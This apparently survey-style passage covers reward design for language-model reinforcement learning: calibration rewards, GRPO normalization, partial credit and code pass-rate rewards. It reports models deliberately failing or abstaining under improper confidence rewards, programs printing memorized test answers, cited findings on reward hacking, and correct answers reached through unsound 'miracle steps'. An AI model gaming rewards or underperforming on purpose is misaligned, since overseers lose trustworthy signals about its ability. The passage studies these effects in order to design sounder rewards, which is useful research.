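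If a model answers a question several times, each answer can count as a vote weighted by its stated confidence. In these tests, that worked better than an ordinary majority vote. On unfamiliar questions, however, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### When a confidence reward pays for deliberate failure

It is tempting to give the calibration term more weight when calibration matters more. This can backfire badly, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They consider any scheme that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer stated with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, and they ask three things of it:

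- Higher confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one.
- Whatever the true probability is, stating it should give the highest average reward.
- A model that states its confidence accurately should earn more on average when it is more likely to be right.

Their theorem turns these conditions into a check that takes a few minutes with pen and paper. As $c$ rises, $f$ must rise and $g$ must fall, and the two slopes must satisfy $c\,f'(c) = -(1-c)\,g'(c)$, so that the gain and the loss from a slightly higher figure balance when the figure is accurate. In addition, at the lowest permitted confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. It is enough to check this at the bottom because an honest model's average reward has slope $f(c) - g(c)$, and that gap only widens as confidence rises. (If the quantities merely stay level, as with the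 ordinary 1-or-0 reward, nothing pays for failure, but nothing encourages accurate confidence either.)

If the Brier term has weight $k$, a right answer at confidence 0 earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0. The check therefore fails for any $k$ above 1. RLCR uses $k = 1$, which is exactly the limit.

With $k = 2$, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-2, the model does best to fail on purpose when its chance $p$ of answering correctly is below 0.5. For example, if $p = 0.3$ and the model honestly states 30% confidence, it earns 1 − 2 × 0.7² = +0.02 for a right answer and −2 × 0.3² = −0.18 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12. The response "Unknown, confidence 0" earns 0. In general, an honest attempt earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative below $p = 0.5$. With the logarithmic score at full weight (Log-1), the threshold is about $p = 0.65$.

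Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each of these rewards. Their datasets included DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics problems, and a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed from each question, sometimes ones the answer depended on. The table gives the share of correct answers by difficulty.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
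|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of its right answers to hard ones under Brier-2, as one would expect if it gives up where its chances are poor. On DeepMath it gave up altogether. Partial failure is probably more dangerous, because a developer who watches only overall accuracy might blame the lost answers on difficult questions.

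The theory identifies the rewards that allow this but doesn't predict when it will happen. On a third collection, BigMath, the model was right on only 32% of the hard problems, well below the 50% threshold, but Brier-2 hardly changed that figure. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the logarithmic score. In an artificial game where the model guessed the next draw from a few random ones, it learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward produced 59.5% accuracy and no sign of collapse.

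Tan and colleagues suggest that designers who prefer the logarithmic score reduce its weight to $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, and clip confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203. With these values, a right answer at the lowest permitted confidence scores the same as a wrong one. The reduced weight kept accuracy on hard HotpotQA-Modified questions at 20.9% and on hard DeepMath problems at 42.6%. Clipping alone would not be enough, because at full weight the floor would have to be about 27% to remove the incentive to fail deliberately, and the model could then no longer express serious doubt.

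A reward can pass the check and still do little to encourage effort on hard questions. Under RLCR, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is $2q$. At a stated confidence of 5%, that is only 0.10, compared with 1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so a rare success on a hard problem gets little reinforcement. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of $c$ for right answers and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for wrong ones, whose gap at low confidence is about half of RLCR's. It passes the check, but accuracy on DeepMath was only 33%, 23% and 29% for the three difficulty levels. The small gap may be the reason, though they did not test this.

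In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers in models that use tools such as web search. One of their rewards cuts the weight of the Brier term to 1/3, which raises the gap at 5% confidence from 0.10 to 0.70. The other gives at least 1 point for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Both keep the incentive to try, so something like them is probably a good starting point for a designer with many hard questions.

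### How the training algorithm can undo the reward

A proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of outcomes that partly depend on chance, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. They traced the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

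Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it sees a question, so that the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, and suppose it is right on 70% of such questions. At a stated confidence of 70%, the Brier term pushes the confidence up with strength 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 after a right answer and down with strength 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 after a wrong one. Since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4, the pushes cancel on average and the confidence stays at 70%. But the rewards within a group differ only because the stated confidences differ, so their standard deviation is roughly proportional to the strength of the push. Dividing by it makes every push about equally strong. Upward pushes then outweigh downward ones by 70 to 30, and the stated confidence drifts toward 100%.

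Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division. Anyone adding a confidence reward to an existing GRPO setup should check this setting first.

Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence figures that the model writes. If it nearly always writes "90%" or "95%", training has few other values to compare. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which, even after training with a calibration reward, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples with a wider range of suitable figures before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each response combines the model's success rate on the question with whether that response was right. The model learns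 the reasoning only from right responses but the confidence figures from all of them.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that, even after RLCR, stated confidences cluster on a few values, and that right and wrong answers share those values. It proposes reserving two special tokens and using the relative probability of one as the confidence. This gives a continuous number that ordinary regression can train directly, without relying on the model to write a useful figure. Damani and colleagues found a much wider spread in their own model, so the severity of the clustering seems to depend on the model and the starting prompt.

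### What trained confidence measures

Even with a sound reward and algorithm, a model can only report what it can detect. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models can detect by training ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. A small add-on read the prediction from the model's internal activity, and training minimized the prediction's squared error, which the Brier score also uses. The test questions covered topics absent from the training questions.

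Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy, the usual measure, from 0.04 (for figures that the untrained models stated in words) to 0.73. But on medical and general science questions, the trained confidence was more closely related to consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, whether or not that option was right. For one model on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often gave high confidence on questions it reliably got wrong.

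On arithmetic, the same model's confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues think this is because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine questions, confidence again followed consistency. They conclude that a model learns how accurate it is on familiar kinds of questions and relies on consistency for other kinds.

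This makes sense, since a model can give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. A model that always leaves out the leak will answer "15 hours" every time, and on an unfamiliar type of problem nothing in its own behaviour would reveal the mistake. In new domains, confidence training should catch errors that vary between attempts, but probably not consistent ones. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning or written reasoning, and a model that reasons at length might catch some mistakes that these models could not.

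An and Xu (2025) reward consistency directly in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. Their model writes ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". "Sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten answers agree in meaning, and "unsure" earns one if fewer do. This alone would reward a model for repeating the same wrong answer, so they add a separate reward for accuracy. On the kind of questions used in training, a method based on correctness labels had a better combined score for answering and abstaining (79.0 against 74.3, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). On TriviaQA, which neither method had trained on, the consistency reward scored higher (70.8 against 49.5). That fits Yax and colleagues' findings, although the comparison is loose because the label-based method used imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

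### Confidence in a partly right answer

All of these rewards treat an answer as either right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, but the RLCR formula extends to it easily. The derivation below is new and has not yet been tested in experiments.

Let $s$ be a mark between 0 and 1, so that "20 hours, €6" might get 0.5, and let $q$ be the mark that the model expects. Replace $a$ with $s$ in the reward. If the mark has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average reward is

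$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s - (q-s)^2\bigr] = \mu - \sigma^2 - (q-\mu)^2.$$

The model still does best by stating the mean, $q = \mu$, which gives it an expected score of $\mu - \sigma^2$. For right-or-wrong marks, the variance $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, so the expected score is again $p^2$. Failing deliberately still gains the model nothing, because the variance of a mark between 0 and 1 is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, so an honest attempt has an expected score of at least $\mu^2$.

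However, the variance term creates a new problem, because it can lead the model to choose a safe response over a riskier one with a higher expected mark. Suppose the model can either write a safe response that certainly gets half marks or try a riskier method that gets full marks with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.5 for the safe response and $p^2$ for the riskier method, so the model should try the riskier method only if $p$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, even though that method has the higher expected mark whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. At $p = 0.6$, the safe response has the higher expected reward, 0.50 compared with 0.36, but its expected mark is 0.1 lower.

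Some users would welcome this caution, but it is a side effect of the formula that the designer may not have intended. Lowering the weight of the squared term makes the model less cautious. At a weight of 1/3, the model gambles above about 0.58.

The stated figure also becomes harder to interpret. An expected mark of 0.5 could mean the model is certain about half of the answer or that it has an even chance of being completely right. A user would need a confidence for each part to tell which.

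### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

The model favors safe answers that earn half marks because the confidence score influences which answer it chooses. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, so a good or bad confidence statement also changes the reward for the answer before it.

This can distort training even when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, seven with a stated confidence of 90% and one with 10%. Under RLCR, the seven score −0.81 and the other scores −0.01, which gives it an advantage of +0.70. That advantage comes entirely from its lower stated confidence, but the update also reinforces every step of its wrong solution.

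*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev et al., 2026) splits each response into a solution and a confidence statement. The solution's tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence statement's tokens get one based only on the Brier score. In the example, all eight solutions would have an advantage of 0, and only the statement of 10% would have a positive advantage.

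With partial credit, the solution's tokens would earn reward only for $s$. The safe response would then earn 0.5 and the gamble would earn $p$, so the model would switch between them at $p = 0.5$ and the bias would disappear. Reporting the expected mark would still maximize the reward for the confidence tokens.

The reward for each confidence statement needs a suitable baseline. Suppose one of eight responses is right and all eight state 20% confidence. The right one gets a Brier reward of −0.64 and the others get −0.04. Relative to the group average, the statement after the right answer has an advantage of about −0.53 and each of the others about +0.08, even though all eight statements are identical. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare confidence statements after right answers only with each other, and do the same for wrong answers. To test this, they fixed solutions to 100 mathematics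 questions, generated 32 confidence statements for each, and used the results to estimate the true advantages. Their method came closer to these estimates than the group average did.

In full training runs, the results were about as good as RLCR's. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.032, compared with 75.0% and 0.043 for RLCR. On the much harder AIME competition problems, accuracy was again equal, but RLCR had the lower calibration error (0.092 compared with 0.126).

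The stronger argument for separate advantages is that they allow rewards that would be dangerous in a combined reward. When Pavlenko and colleagues added the logarithmic score to the combined reward, the model often learned to refuse to answer and state a very low confidence. With separate advantages, the same score was harmless. Training was slower at first, but after 1,024 steps accuracy on MATH500 was 76.7%.

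In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also separate the two objectives, and they argue that the updates for accuracy and for calibration conflict. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR rewards both, because the proof concerns which response earns the highest reward, and updates can still conflict during training. Even when the objectives are separated, confidence needs a proper score. Tan and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues' reward, which depends on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper.

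Rewarding the solution and the confidence statement separately works only if a script can tell where one ends and the other begins. It also requires enough responses with each outcome. If only one response in a group is right, there is no other confidence statement to compare its own with, so that statement's advantage is 0. Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32, which is usually enough for two outcomes. A scheme with marks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would divide the same 32 responses among five outcomes, so a designer would have to use larger groups or merge neighbouring marks.

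## Giving partial credit for partly correct final results

The verifier for the pool question has two reference numbers, so it can compare them separately and give "20 hours, €6" a mark of 0.5. Verifiers can also give partial marks to a program that passes 7 of 10 tests, or a letter that follows one of two formatting instructions. These marks are easy to compute and fairly objective. Their effect on training is harder to predict, because a model that reliably earns half marks may stop exploring answers that would earn full marks.

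### Splitting the result

The usual scheme scores each part 0 or 1 and averages the scores. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, applied it to exam questions with several sub-questions. Because the sub-answers were worded in many ways, a trained model compared them with the references. Its judgments matched those of human experts 96.8% of the time. On a set of hard science questions, the policy trained this way scored 79.2, compared with 76.7 without the sub-question verifier and 75.5 without any reinforcement learning. Most of the difference came from free-form questions. But the trained verifier also accepts correct answers in unexpected wording, so partial credit may not account for all of the gain.

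*StructVRM* gives two formulas for averaging scores, which can give different results when sub-questions have different numbers of blanks. Suppose one sub-question has one blank, another has three, and the model correctly fills in only the first sub-question's blank. Averaging within each sub-question and then across them gives 0.5, while averaging over all the blanks gives 0.25. Training steers the policy toward answers that earn more reward, so the choice of formula partly determines what it learns.

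Splitting a question into separately graded parts can also reward guessing. *StructVRM* turns some multiple-choice questions into sets of true-or-false statements. With four statements, random guessing scores 0.5 on average under partial credit, but gets all four right only one time in sixteen. Deducting as much for a wrong answer as a right one earns brings the average score from guessing down to 0.

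Applying the same deduction to each part lets a model answer the parts it is sure of and abstain on the rest. When the question was graded as a whole, a model that was 90% sure of the pool's filling time and 60% sure of the cost had to leave everything blank at a threshold of 0.75. If each part has its own penalty and its own "I don't know" option, giving the time earns +0.6 on average and giving the cost earns −0.6. The model's best response is "20 hours, and I don't know the cost", which is what most users would want.

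Sometimes one part of an answer depends on another. In "30 hours, €18" the cost is wrong only because the time is wrong, and a school examiner would probably give the second mark anyway. A script could do the same by checking that the cost is €0.60 times the stated hours, but "0 hours, €0" would also pass.

### What half a point does to a group

A writing task might have two constraints, each worth 0.5. Early in training, the model samples eight responses, of which four meet one constraint and four meet neither. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the average score is 0.25, and training favours the four responses that score 0.5.

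In a later group, six responses meet one constraint, one meets both and one meets neither. The average reward under partial credit is 0.5, so the full solution has an advantage of +0.5, compared with +0.875 under the right-or-wrong reward. The last column of the table shows a smaller reward for half-right responses.

| Responses | Right-or-wrong | 0.5 for one constraint | 0.2 for one constraint |
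|---|---|---|---|
| Early group: 4 meet one | 0 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Early group: 4 meet neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Later group: 1 meets both | +0.875 | +0.50 | +0.725 |
| Later group: 6 meet one | −0.125 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Later group: 1 meets neither | −0.125 | −0.50 | −0.275 |

Partial credit helps in the early group and dilutes the signal in the later one. Let $f$ be the share of full solutions, $n$ the share of complete failures, and $c$ the credit for everything in between. The average reward is $f + c(1-f-n)$, so half-right responses have a positive advantage only if

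$$c > \frac{f}{f+n}.$$

When half-right responses receive partial credit of $c = 0.5$, training encourages them whenever full solutions are rarer than complete failures. Capping partial credit lowers $c$, so training stops encouraging these responses sooner.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation partly undoes a cap on partial credit. In the early group, the advantages after division are +1 and −1 whether half-right responses earn 0.5, 0.2 or 0.01. A designer who wants partial credit to have only a small effect on training should therefore leave out the division.

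### Why half-right answers can hold a model back

The table doesn't show how often the model writes each kind of response. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied which outputs gain probability during training and found that likely but mediocre outputs can gain it at the expense of the best ones.

One of their simulations has five possible outputs. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the other three have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward at the start is 0, so each output's advantage equals its reward. In this simple model, the push toward an output is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre output and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best one. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the mediocre output's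 rapid rise makes the best output less likely at first.

Once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, the model rarely tries anything else and progress almost stops, even though the training reward looks good the whole time. When Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre output a reward of −1 instead of 0.8, the model moved directly toward the best output.

They also prove that the delay can be made arbitrarily long by making the best output rare enough at the start. If $p$ is the best output's starting probability, they show that training takes time of order at least $p^{-14/13}$ with the mediocre reward and at most $p^{-1}$ without it. The guaranteed ratio between the two therefore grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so making the best output a million times rarer only about triples it. Actual delays may be much longer than the proof guarantees.

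The proof assumes that outputs have nothing in common, so learning one neither helps nor hinders learning another. Shang and colleagues show that this assumption matters a lot. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, making either likelier also makes the other likelier, so the attraction to the mediocre output need not get in the way. If making one likelier makes the other less likely, the model may never reach the best output. Much of the disagreement about partial credit seems to be about whether learning partly correct answers helps a model reach correct ones.

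In their experiment with real language models, they added two constraints to ordinary prompts, using the same pair throughout each dataset. The constraints came from IFBench, a collection of checkable instructions such as "the response must start with a verb". They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, once with partial credit of 0.5 for each constraint met and once with a right-or-wrong reward of 1 only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the right-or-wrong reward. When it initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same pattern.

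The right-or-wrong reward worked better only some of the time. In the setting where it led the model to learn both constraints, this happened in only about half of the runs, and the model learned neither in the others. For some other pairs, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, while the right-or-wrong reward failed, often because the model almost never met both at the start. Shang and colleagues chose pairs that illustrated each behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common each one is.

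The right-or-wrong reward also had favourable conditions, with 96 responses per prompt for Qwen. If the model meets both constraints 1% of the time, a group of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one full solution, compared with 8% for a group of eight.

### Counting the tests a program passes

Programming lends itself most naturally to partial credit because a problem often comes with dozens of tests. The obvious reward is the pass rate, the share of tests the program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the pass rate with a reward of 1 for passing every test, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO, and also trained one of them using RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

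In their main GRPO run, the pass-rate reward sped up early improvement but did not improve the final result. Across the four comparisons, it changed the share of test problems solved at the first attempt by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points. With 16 attempts per problem, it did worse in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. It also didn't help the model solve new problems. In the main run, the two rewards led to the same outcome on 97% of the training problems.

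The early speedup was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplified small differences between failing programs, as in the early group above.

The pass-rate rewards did provide a signal, since 77.5% of groups with any difference in reward contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether this signal moved the model toward correct programs. They took 392 problems for which the model had produced no correct program and used a stronger model to find one for each. After a single pass-rate update, the correct program was barely more likely, because some responses in a group raised its probability while others lowered it, and these effects mostly cancelled.

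In one of their examples, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers into a single enormous integer and then divided by each number. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the large ones. Another program used a more promising method but failed every test because of a bug. The program with a method too slow for the large tests therefore had a much higher pass rate than the one that needed a small repair.

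To see how common this was, they had DeepSeek-R1 sort the wrong programs into near misses, which were close to the correct solution, and dead ends, which used a different algorithm, were too slow, or fitted only the tests. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, training encouraged at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss. These figures depend on DeepSeek-R1's judgment, but they fit the flat results.

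### Weights, gates and caps

A test suite usually contains many more easy tests than hard ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Binary* for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's attempts passed each one. A solution's pass rate then mostly measures success on easy tests. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias because the number of easy tests causes it.

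Giving hard tests more weight isn't enough. In one example, there are 100 easy tests, which 95% of attempts pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Weighted by difficulty, divided by number of similar tests | 0.14 | 0.41 |

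The last row is the reward in their method, VeRPO. If $\rho_j$ is the share of current attempts that pass test $j$, the weight of that test is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)},$$

where $\alpha$ is 2 and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate. In effect, each level of difficulty gets a fixed budget, which its tests share. The weights change as the model improves. VeRPO adds a separate reward for passing every test, so that a complete solution still stands out.

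With up to four attempts per problem and feedback after each, VeRPO reached 40.4% on problems from the programming site Codeforces, compared with 31.6% for GRPO with the right-or-wrong reward and 29.4% for the plain pass rate. Partial credit accounts for only part of this gain, since VeRPO scored 34.7% without its test-level reward. Adding the plain pass rate, or weights for difficulty alone, raised that score by about one point or less. With a single attempt per problem, VeRPO's average gain over GRPO on six benchmarks was 1.3 points. The weighting seems to help, but the evidence comes from one team testing its own method.

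The method also gives a lot of weight to tests that few programs pass. If the example had only one hard test, that test would count 4.5 times as much as the 100 easy ones together. A faulty test that few programs pass would be weighted like a hard one, so a designer should check the tests before using this method.

Another remedy is a gate, which withholds points until a program passes a whole group of tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics groups its tests into subtasks, and *MiMo* (2025), which describes a language model from Xiaomi, borrowed the idea for training. In its strict version, a program earns the points for a difficulty level only if it passes all tests at that level and at every easier one. In its soft version, each test passed earns an equal share of its level's points. Li and colleagues tried a difficulty-weighted reward inspired by *MiMo*, but without gates, and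 it did no better than the right-or-wrong reward.

A strict gate makes partial credit rarer, but it blocks some tricks that earn credit without solving the problem. A program that always prints "no" may pass half of the tests for a yes-or-no problem, but it would earn nothing if each level required both answers. In the pool example, a gate could give credit for the cost only when the time is also right. "€12" on its own would then earn nothing, which seems fair because the cost depends on the time.

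Gates matter most when parts of the score can be earned without understanding the problem. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. The partial credit was meant to address two common failures, crashes and missing output, but a one-line program that prints "hello" also earns 0.6. A program that passes half of the tests earns only 0.2 more.

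*Physics-R1* (2026) compared a right-or-wrong reward for physics problems with a five-component reward, and recommends the simpler one. The additional components could reward the formatting of formulas even when the physics was wrong. If formatting matters, it is safer to require it before awarding any points than to award points for it. If a designer does want to reward valid syntax early in training, capping that reward at about 0.05 would leave nearly the whole scale for correctness, provided the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

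### Programs written for the tests

A program can pass tests by recognizing their inputs and printing stored answers. If the prompt includes three of the ten tests with their expected outputs, a program that stores only those three answers gets 0.3 when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and 0 when the reward requires passing all ten.

This was one reason for the reward used to train DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model from Luo, Tan and colleagues. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, rewarding only complete success was meant to stop the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases. The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* adds that, for problems with many tests, the reward used the 15 hardest. Easy tests therefore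 could not earn points or outweigh the harder ones. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a similar reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer.

It is less clear how often pass-rate rewards teach models to special-case tests. Li and colleagues found programs that fitted only the tests, but counted them together with slow programs and wrong algorithms. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many attempts, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned exploits through reinforcement learning very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Stronger models may well find exploits more easily, and *Steering RL Training* notes that models often hack rewards without any such prompt. The better-documented problem with pass-rate rewards is that they favour programs that pass the easy tests but cannot be extended to pass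 the harder ones.

It is also fairly easy to avoid rewarding special-casing. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), the model receives one failing public test after each attempt, but its reward is the pass rate on hidden tests, so printing the public tests' answers does not by itself raise the reward.

Under all-or-nothing rewards, a single faulty test makes every correct program fail. Luo and colleagues kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests, after finding that flawed or missing tests could destabilize training. If the reward is the pass rate instead, one faulty test among fifty lowers a correct program's reward by only 0.02. So partial credit is more attractive when nobody can clean the tests.

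### Closeness to the right answer

A verifier can also give credit for a result that is close to the reference, even if no part of it is right. This is usually worse. In the pool problem, a blind guess of 19 hours would earn more credit than an answer of 15 hours from someone who forgot the leak, or the 30 hours from the response with the arithmetic slip, because 19 is closer to 20.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to produce a target text. One reward required an exact match, and the other depended on how many single-character edits separated the output from the target. The edit-based reward led to fewer exact matches, probably because a close approximation received almost as much reward as an exact match.

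In a Stanford course project on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, Chen gave valid formulas that missed the target a limited reward for coming close. The limit keeps a near miss from earning as much as a correct answer, but it can't make closeness informative, because a formula that gives 99 may have nothing in common with one that gives 100.

Basing partial credit on closeness makes sense when a nearly correct answer is useful in itself, as with a forecast or a measurement. If a two-hour error harms the user twice as much as a one-hour error, the reward can penalize it twice as much.

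### Partial credit first, right-or-wrong later

The strongest case for partial credit comes from problems that the model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such problems from Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it so that no model could have seen solutions in training. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

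Training with the right-or-wrong reward made no progress because every reward was 0. Training with the pass rate made progress for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Starting with the pass rate and then switching to the right-or-wrong reward worked. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, but then performance rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

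Each training step used 48 problems with 16 responses each, or 768 programs. Even a success rate of a few tenths of a percent gives a couple of correct programs per step, and under the right-or-wrong reward, training encourages only those. Rewarding the pass rate made full solutions possible, and removing that reward allowed the rare full solutions to dominate.

Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule, using the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 steps, and gained nothing, probably because their models could already solve many of the problems. But Sun and colleagues report that a short warm-up made training faster and smoother when full solutions were rare but not absent.

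A warm-up can also fail. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution. Mixing in easier examples is an alternative. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that this worked with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, while several methods designed for when the model earns no reward failed. But the easier examples have to be the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of their model on puzzles about recognizing colour patterns and another on similarly difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers. Only the pattern puzzles prepared the model for the target family, which was also about patterns.

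### Choosing from what the model already produces

All this suggests sampling from the current model before choosing a reward. A designer can draw perhaps 128 responses per question and count the full solutions, partial solutions and complete failures. Counting how often the model gets each part right also helps, because Shang and colleagues' models got stuck when one part was much easier than another.

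| What the samples contain | Reasonable reward |
|---|---|
| About one full solution per training group, or more | Right-or-wrong |
| Full solutions in few groups, but several per training step | Right-or-wrong with larger groups, perhaps after a short warm-up with partial credit |
| No full solutions, but partial ones of varying quality | Partial credit until full solutions appear, then right-or-wrong |
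| No full solutions, and partial credit soon levels off | Easier questions of the same kind |

With eight responses per group, the top row corresponds to a success rate of about one in eight. At that rate, two thirds of the groups already give a signal. The cut-offs are rough and are based on experiments with small models, mostly on code.

The table assumes that only a complete result is useful. If users benefit from half an answer, as with the pool's filling time, partial credit belongs in the final reward too. The designer can set $c$ to what half an answer is worth to users and track the share of full solutions separately from the average reward. If the average rises while that share stays flat, the model may be learning to solve only the easy half.

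Li and colleagues found that the pass rate barely moved the model toward a correct program in groups without a full solution, so a rule that automatically limits partial credit to those groups would use it where it helped little. Before relying on partial credit there, it makes sense to read a few dozen of the highest-scoring failures. If most need only a small repair, the partial credit is probably moving the model toward a correct program. If they resemble the program with the enormous integer, it is rewarding a dead end. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how the model reached its result.

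## Giving credit for progress in the reasoning

Checking only the result gives full marks to the pool response that was a lucky guess and none to the one that used a sound method but had one slip. Correcting either mistake requires process supervision, which rewards or penalizes the intermediate steps as well as the result. Many schemes correct only one of the two mistakes.

### Right answers from unsound steps

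In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the right-or-wrong reward, then looked for faulty derivations behind its correct answers on four sets of math problems. After an automated first pass, four annotators sorted the faults into six kinds.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0 | 34 |
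| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct *x* = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question needs | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

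A miracle step leaves the answer with no derivation, so it is a more serious fault than an unchecked division, which a teacher might overlook. To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. The researchers suspect the model had memorized many of the answers before this training began, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

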